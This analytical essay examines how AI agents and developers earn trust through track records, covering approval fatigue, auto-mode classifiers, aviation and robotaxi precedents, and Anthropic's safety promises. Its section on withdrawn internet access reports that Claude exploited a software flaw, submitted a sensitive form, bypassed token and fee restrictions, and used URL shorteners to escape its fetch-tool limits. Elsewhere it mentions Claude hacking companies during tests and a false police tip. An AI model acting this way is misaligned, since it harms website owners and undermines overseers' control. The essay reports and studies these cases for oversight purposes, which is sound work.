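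Removing the approval step changes what evidence people need, even if the agent does the same work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a programmer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of a possible failure matters much more, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks. The agent's consistency also matters, because it will make the next such decision alone.

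### The steps of a sound scheme

Suppose a shop has an AI agent that answers complaints, and the shop wants to let it issue refunds too. It could start with refunds of up to $50 on recent orders. The limit caps the damage from any one mistake and keeps the trials similar enough for their results to be counted together.

A shop can start by having an AI agent propose refunds while a clerk decides whether to issue them. The shop logs each proposal, the clerk's decision and whether the refund later turned out to be right. Beforehand, it also sets a threshold for letting the agent issue refunds itself, such as fewer than one wrong refund in 1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 proposals without a mistake would support that, provided the clerk notices mistakes.

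If the agent meets the threshold, it may issue refunds of up to $50 without asking for approval. It still has to ask before issuing larger ones, because its record with small refunds is weak evidence of how it would handle large ones, which attract more determined fraud.

The shop also needs a way to take the permission back. Once the clerk stops approving refunds, nobody is adding to the record unless the shop keeps checking a sample. Suppose it checks one refund in twenty, and a software update raises the agent's error rate to one in a hundred. On average the shop will find the first error after

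20 × 100 = 2,000 refunds

By then the agent will have made about 20 mistakes, costing at most $1,000. With a $5,000 limit, they could have cost $100,000. The shop must also still employ someone who can handle refunds, or it will hesitate to suspend the agent.

### How people extend permissions in practice

People who use coding agents seldom follow such a scheme, but they give the agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Among people who had signed up since mid-September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

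Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and argues against rules that would make people approve every action.

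Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration also rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation.

These figures do not show whether people extend permission because the agent has been reliable or because they have got used to using it. The best evidence for reliability comes from Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company are unusual users.

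The comparison between new and experienced users has a further weakness. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to let it work on its own from the start. Some new users may also have wanted auto-approval all along but taken a while to find the setting.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents its customers had built. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, agents gain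 some of their autonomy because their tasks are long, regardless of their track record.

### Evidence of habit

Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its individual requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the low rejection rate to "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. The rate alone does not prove this, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

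Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

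The planted command was plainly dangerous, so most of the testers who approved it probably had not read it properly. Fifty harmless requests are arguably a good reason to expect another harmless one, but that would justify reading less carefully only if reading were difficult.

This makes a log of approved actions poor evidence of good behaviour. If people approve 97 percent of harmless commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval is

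0.97/0.864 ≈ 1.12

A company that extended an agent's permissions because staff had approved thousands of the agent's requests would be relying mostly on their habit of clicking "approve."

Many users no longer received any approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

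In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace manual approval with "auto mode" as Claude Code's default for most individual and team plans. A separate automated classifier now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code automatically goes back to asking the user for approval.

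The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4 percent if all 720 attempts are treated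 as independent, but about 4 percent if the repetitions added no information.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. They are still persuasive evidence that auto mode works better than what users were doing before. But doing better than a reviewer who misses 86 percent of dangerous commands is a low standard, and meeting it does not show that the agent can be trusted with more freedom. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

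Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, accept that people cannot read everything coding agents produce. They propose that programmers instead inspect selected evidence, such as the agent's main decisions, assumptions and uncertainty, and keep reviewing the code after deployment. This would make better use of people's attention, but if the agent selects the evidence, reviewers depend on it not to leave out anything important.

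Users probably give agents more permission over time both because the agents are reliable and out of habit, and the evidence for habit is stronger for single commands. A better test would give two groups of users agents with different error rates and see whether users allowed the less reliable agent less freedom.

### Twin-engine airliners

For forty years, aviation regulators have also expanded permissions based on track record, under much stricter rules. From 1953, US rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. Piston engines failed fairly often, and an aircraft that lost one had to land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved much more reliable, so in 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it raised the limit to 180.

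Both the aircraft and the airline had to qualify. Each aircraft-engine combination needed a low rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world's fleet. The airline normally needed a year's experience with that combination before it could fly the 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly the 180-minute ones.

The table shows the shutdown rates the FAA's standards allow. The last column gives the chance that the remaining engine also stops on the way to an airport, calculated as the rate times the length of the diversion. The bottom row uses 330 minutes, a limit the FAA approved for some Boeing 777s in 2011.

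| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | about 1 in 18,000 |

The permitted diversion time almost tripled, but the chance of losing the second engine fell, because the FAA required a lower failure rate for each extension. Airlines must also keep monitoring their engines, and any airline whose engine shutdown rate rises above a set level must investigate and report to the FAA.

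The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost power in both over the Atlantic. Mechanics had fitted a mismatched part, which caused a fuel leak, and the crew, unaware of the leak, fed fuel from the good side to the leaking side. The pilots glided to the Azores and everyone survived. A low shutdown rate offered little protection against a mistake that affected both engines.

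Regulators have sometimes accepted tests in place of a track record. In 1995, before the twin-engine Boeing 777 had carried a paying passenger, the FAA approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport. The approval followed a test programme that included 1,000 flights. AI developers would like similar treatment for each new model, but Boeing and the FAA knew much better than AI developers do which failures to test for, because they already had ten years of experience with long twin-engine flights.

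### Driverless taxis

California permits driverless taxis in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. Unlike the aviation rules, these steps did not depend on reaching a fixed failure rate.

On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

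The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, eleven weeks after the commission had expanded them. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the company had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver by then, but nobody could tell from that record how frankly the company would describe a bad crash.

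Waymo kept its permits. Its published data through September 2025 covered 127 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's calculation, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80 percent fewer with any injury. Waymo must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of its crash count.

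Nobody could have discovered from Waymo's injury figures that its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, since the cars had not hit any of the children getting on or off. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 such cases, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December.

### What AI agents lack

An AI agent's failures can be harder to count than engine shutdowns or car crashes. The crew knows when an engine stops, and a crash usually leaves damage and often involves a second driver who will report it. An agent's action may leave no visible trace, and whether it was a failure may depend on what the user wanted. Deleting a file, for example, is useful when the user asked for it but can be disastrous otherwise.

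An engine type stays in service for decades with modest changes, so its hours of use add up to a meaningful record. Waymo changes its software more often, but its cars keep doing the same job on similar roads. AI developers replace their models within months, and people immediately give the new ones harder work, which means that much less of the old record applies to the new models.

The FAA and the DMV could refuse or withdraw permission, but no regulator decides how much a general-purpose coding agent may do without human approval. The developer sets the default and its customers can usually loosen it, so the parties that gain from more autonomy also decide when the agent's record justifies it.

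### Anthropic withdraws internet access

Developers do sometimes reduce autonomy themselves. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken during tests and internal work:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
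- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to escape the limits of its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

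In one case that became public, Philadelphia police said that a false homicide tip had come from an Anthropic AI. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October. Fortune dates the tip to July and reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

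*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the cut covers all such evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The company had found the new cases in a review that began in July. It acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

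Anthropic was right to withdraw the permission from all its internal evaluations at once, since it did not yet know how far the problem extended. Its plan for restoring access is weaker. The permission stays withdrawn "until we are confident," a standard that Anthropic will judge for itself and no one else can check. An airline in a comparable position would have to lower its engine shutdown rate, which the FAA can check.

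The withdrawal did not apply to customers, and later in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The two decisions are compatible because auto mode has a check that blocks risky actions, while some of Anthropic's evaluations run without the safeguards in its released models. Still, Anthropic reduced autonomy where this mainly inconvenienced its own researchers and increased it in a product it sells. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

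### From the agent's record to its developer

A reliable agent is good evidence that its developer can build that sort of agent, but the developer does not deserve all the credit. Anthropic found that the model, the user and the product's design together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. If a user steps in three times during a session and the work turns out well, the result partly reflects the user's skill.

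Developers also need the competence to know what their agents have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that uncovered Claude's hacks of three companies. The search relied on AI agents to review about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but it missed a fourth case from January 2026. Anthropic found that case only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, so for about seven months its record looked better than it was, even to Anthropic. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious. This wider search makes the later record more credible because it would probably have found any other break-ins.

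Publishing such findings is evidence of candour, but its strength depends on whether the company could have kept them secret. If a trustworthy developer would publish an embarrassing incident 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 30 percent, publication has a likelihood ratio of 3. If police or government agencies already know about the incident, an untrustworthy developer might publish 75 percent of the time to get ahead of the news, and the ratio drops to 1.2. Hiding the fourth break-in would also have been risky, because METR was about to receive the transcripts that contained it. Such pressure makes honest reporting more likely but weaker as evidence of the developer's character.

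A developer's readiness to cut an agent's permissions is hardest to judge when its record is good, because nothing has gone wrong that would require a cut. Anthropic's suspension of web access is some evidence of readiness, since the company depends on its tests and they are less realistic without the live internet. A developer would provide stronger evidence by restricting an agent that customers were paying for, before a regulator asked and while competitors left theirs unrestricted.

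## Public records of promises kept, changed and broken

Outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its public promises, but those promises also attract customers, staff and investors, whether or not the developer intends to honor them.

### What makes a record evidence

A promise has to be precise enough for people to tell whether it has been broken. In a 2025 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that there are "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". He didn't name the risks, so it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking his word, and the fact that nobody has caught him breaking it is very little evidence that he has kept it.

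Anthropic has also made much more precise promises. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a goal that the company set on 19 February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic would build its own method for finding jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) related to chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September.

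Because Anthropic published this goal beforehand, it could not choose the target after seeing the result. It also said it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. But Anthropic did the comparison itself, and keeping the promise required little sacrifice, since any company that sells access to a model wants to know the model's weaknesses. The result is therefore better evidence of competence than of restraint, which a company would show more clearly by keeping a promise that went against its interests.

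Outsiders also need to know about the failures. If a company makes 20 promises, keeps 12 and publishes only those 12, readers will think it kept every promise. Anthropic moves goals it has "completed or meaningfully modified" to a public archive. This is good practice because readers can then find the goals that the company changed instead of meeting.

Outsiders cannot verify some promises themselves, however honest the company is. For example, they cannot see who has access to the files that contain a model's weights, so they have to take the company's word that it is restricting access as promised, unless an inspector checks.

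### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all 16 companies had kept the commitments.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text. For example, they asked whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it reported its models' limitations. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores each. The two agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, which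 excluded leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent and the other ten 41 percent. Scores also varied a great deal between commitments:

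| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (testing models by attacking them) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The last figure is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 23 percent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues score as zero in one place and 100 percent in another. Either figure is the lowest of the eight scores.

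A company got a zero whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even if it had kept its commitment in private. Wang and colleagues admit that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. They defend the rule by pointing out that the companies had made their promises very publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also lets a company raise its own score by publishing more.

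The rule makes a zero hard to interpret. Suppose that 60 percent of companies that keep a commitment publish evidence of it, and that 10 percent of those that don't keep it publish something that looks like evidence. A score of one then multiplies the odds that a company kept the commitment by 6, and a zero multiplies them by

0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44

Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, because details could help a thief. If only 20 percent of companies that keep the commitment publish evidence of it, and 5 percent of those that break it appear to, a score of zero multiplies the odds that a company kept the commitment by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. A zero is therefore only weak evidence against a company, and the low average for model weights mainly shows that companies are secretive about security. They could probably say more, though, since each of the three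 indicators was met by at least one company.

The scoring also raises the results by giving full points for marking output to companies that make no audio or image models. This adds 4 of the 30 possible points, or 13 percentage points, to their scores. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average for marking output was 84 percent, compared with 92 percent among all companies.

Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's 83 percent therefore means that it had published evidence of doing something towards 25 of 30 items, not that it kept 83 percent of its promises. A broken promise would have lowered its score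 no more than publishing nothing.

Much of this is because the commitments were vague. The companies promised to "protect children" without anyone specifying what would be enough, and Wang and colleagues doubt that such general commitments mean much. They recommend precise wording, different commitments for different kinds of company, and a public report some months later. The report should also explain what the company did differently because of its promise. For example, all 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

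### What other indices count

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang and colleagues' method, scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects. Developers get points for disclosing information whether or not they promised to. The average score was about 41 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed many of the indicators.

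In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades AI companies' safety practices. The best grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company that openly described weak safeguards could score well on transparency and get poor ratings from the experts. One that had promised very little could keep every promise and score badly on both. The White House study is the most relevant for judging whether a developer keeps its word, but it covers only a single date. If a company met a commitment in 2024 and abandoned it in 2026, its score would stay the same.

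### A promise kept at a cost

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was built on if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help create biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level.

One of these commitments came due in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level. Anthropic (2026) later explained that in several cases its models were clearly close to a threshold, but it was not sure they had crossed it. It introduced the safeguards anyway, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. The safeguards have hurt Anthropic commercially. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling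 point against Anthropic.

This is good evidence because Anthropic made the promise 20 months before it had to keep it, the promise was fairly definite, and anyone can see some of the result by asking the model about dangerous pathogens. A developer that cared only about sales could have used the uncertainty about the threshold as an excuse to wait.

The one blemish is that on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the third level's standard for protecting model weights from theft, eight days before activating it. The standard had covered theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state, and the change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees who might steal a model. That may well be right, but someone who knew only that Anthropic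 had met its third level would not have known that the level had just become easier to meet.

OpenAI's September 2026 training pause probably cost more than these safeguards. But outsiders would need to know which published rule required the pause before they could count it as a promise kept.

### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, in force until February 2026, let the company deploy a model that had crossed the threshold for the third level only after introducing the required safeguards.

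Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

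- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

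Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, one of whom is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not all of its competitors are careful. People most fear an accident in this kind of race, and it is also where Anthropic most wants to be free to continue.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It gave other reasons too:

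- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to rule out a strong claim that they were safe but not enough to show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had done less than it had hoped.
- The higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

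Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that doing so would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

The argument about careless competitors is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in September 2023. By its own account, it had hoped that governments would be helping by the time the harder requirements applied. When that looked unlikely, keeping the promise looked much harder, but a promise to pause is only useful if the developer keeps it even then.

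Anthropic partly replaced its old commitments with disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also publishes a roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Outsiders will learn more about what Anthropic does but will have fewer promises to hold it to.

Anthropic's website lists four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, making nine in under three years (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with the newer versions, so readers can see what wording has changed.

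### When a revision is a breach

Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy. Earlier versions even allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without comparable safeguards. This raises the question of whether anyone can complain about the revisions.

Whether a changed promise counts as broken depends partly on when the company changes it. A developer that reaches the point at which it must pause and then rewrites the rule has broken its promise, even if the rule allowed revisions. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic did not do this. It changed its policy before it reached the higher levels, and it wrote that the situation of a careful developer falling behind careless ones had "not yet arisen". This counts in its favour, but it also means that Anthropic acted on a forecast, while the old exception was for a competitor that had already passed a threshold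 or was about to.

It also matters who was relying on the promise and how much warning they got. People may have joined Anthropic because of the commitment to pause, and legislators may have seen less need for a law. With six months' notice that the commitment would end, they could have adjusted. Instead, Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, and its rules allow it to do the same next time.

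The change was therefore not a breach in the narrow sense, because Anthropic never failed to pause when the commitment required it. But people who thought the commitment constrained Anthropic were mistaken, since it held only as long as Anthropic continued to agree with it. They should assume that the new promises to delay have the same limit.

A record of promises should list revisions separately, because otherwise they distort the count. Suppose that developers make 100 promises, withdraw 30 before they fall due, keep 63 of the others and break 7. They have kept 90 percent of the promises that came due, but anyone who relied on all 100 got what was promised only 63 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure is even more misleading if developers mostly withdraw the promises that are hardest to keep, because it then mainly covers the easier ones.

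Revisions can add commitments as well as weaken them. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, but also extended the permitted interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reasons for these changes were mostly practical, and some are convincing.

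Revising a promise is also evidence about a developer's character, though often weak evidence. Suppose 40 percent of trustworthy developers would have dropped the commitment to pause, because they accept the argument about careless competitors, and 80 percent of untrustworthy developers would have dropped it. Anthropic's decision to drop it then halves the odds that Anthropic is trustworthy. Someone who thinks nearly every sensible company would have dropped it has little reason to change her estimate.

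### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, drew up a list of nine items about Anthropic's recent conduct. He was dissatisfied with the company's response to criticism of a leaked AI safety bill it had drafted for Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 21 October with a list of his own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's items and summarises Amodei's answers.

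| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business |
| 2. Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| 4. Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| 5. The end of the unilateral commitment to pause | Necessary for flexibility |
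| 6. A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside the main policy | Necessary for flexibility |
| 7. A letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking on a misconfiguration | Could have been handled better |
| 8. The comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| 9. The draft bill, which would override parts of state law | Could have been handled better |

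The first four items break no promise. Amodei points out that they came before his public call for developers to slow down, which is a fair defence of past conduct. If he meant the call, Anthropic's conduct on items 3 and 4 should change, and outsiders can watch for that.

Item 6 may matter a good deal more than it seems to. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic meets this requirement partly through the separate compliance framework, which, according to Calvin, has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If so, the promises that a court could enforce leave out an important part of the danger. A few weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something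 looks wrong, and the compliance framework concerns what they are required to do.

Item 7 gives the most reason to doubt Anthropic's own reports. The company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals in Claude, and later walked that back. It may have been an honest mistake, but the company's first account was too favourable to itself, and most of what outsiders know about the conduct of Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic.

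On item 9, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, wrote that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He defended the draft bill as a text for discussion and promised clearer wording on the powers of the states. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard. He objected especially that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model. He thinks it should be able to block the model first and argue afterwards. Whether Anthropic kept to its condition is hard to settle because it had never defined "very strong".

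Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He acknowledged that people could find an ulterior motive for each. The table lists possible motives and likely costs.

| Amodei's item | Likely cost | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53 | Political risk | The law makes rivals publish what Anthropic already did |
| Strict biological safeguards | Lost sales | Fear of blame for an attack |
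| Delaying Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity |
| An essay proposing AI policy | Political friction | Influence over the rules |
| A clash with the US Department of War | Government business | Approval from staff and the public |
| Support for export controls | Political friction | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Revenue | Protection against copying |
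| Detailed reports on its models | Work, and material for critics | Appeal to cautious customers |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | A share of the company | Goodwill before its shares went on sale |

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and sees no sinister scheme behind them, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

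The delay of Mythos is probably the strongest item in the record. Constantin reports that Anthropic had models of this class as early as February, so the wait for general release lasted about four months rather than two. Amodei believes Anthropic gave up much of its lead by waiting. Ordinary testing would have taken some of those four months, so caution does not account for the full delay. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing. Marketing could explain a dramatic announcement, but it is a less convincing explanation for months without general sales.

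Support for SB 53 is weaker evidence. Anthropic publicly urged California to pass it, and Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version. However, the law mostly required things Anthropic was already doing, so supporting it was a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a developer without a safety framework. The gift of stock, which may be generous, has little to do with whether Anthropic would stop a dangerous training run.

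Amodei claims that his list far outweighs Calvin's. Comparing the lists by length or total cost is not very informative, because each man chose his own examples. A large company makes so many decisions in a year that a loyal chief executive could nearly always find nine good ones and a determined critic nine bad ones. Readers can learn more by deciding what they want to trust Anthropic to do and then looking for the relevant items.

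Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible, and he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A company with this strategy will accept many losses, including lost sales and a shorter lead, as long as it stays near the front. All nine of his examples are of this kind. They are good evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses for safety, but they don't show what it would do in the hardest case, where safety required giving up its position at the front.

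Items 5 and 8 on Calvin's list are relevant here. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if other developers did not, and someone at the company later said that safety is impossible from second place. Amodei regrets how the company handled the comment, but the comment is close to a blunt summary of his strategy. Outsiders should therefore expect Anthropic to be more careful than a company that cares only about profit, but not to fall behind voluntarily.

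### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it.

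The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

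The signatories are an impressively varied group, but their agreement proves less than it might seem to. An accelerationist who signs probably doesn't want Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, and may simply dislike its talk of danger. Few of the signatories can know more about Anthropic's conduct than a careful reader does. Their signatures show that the company's reputation has suffered, but the case against it has to rest on the charges themselves.

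Most of the charges can be checked. Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, as a comparison of the two versions of the policy shows. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, since Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation of what it was giving up and why. The Center also says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, which would be a serious inconsistency in a company that warns against it. Investors and the public can check that claim against the documents Anthropic filed for the share sale.

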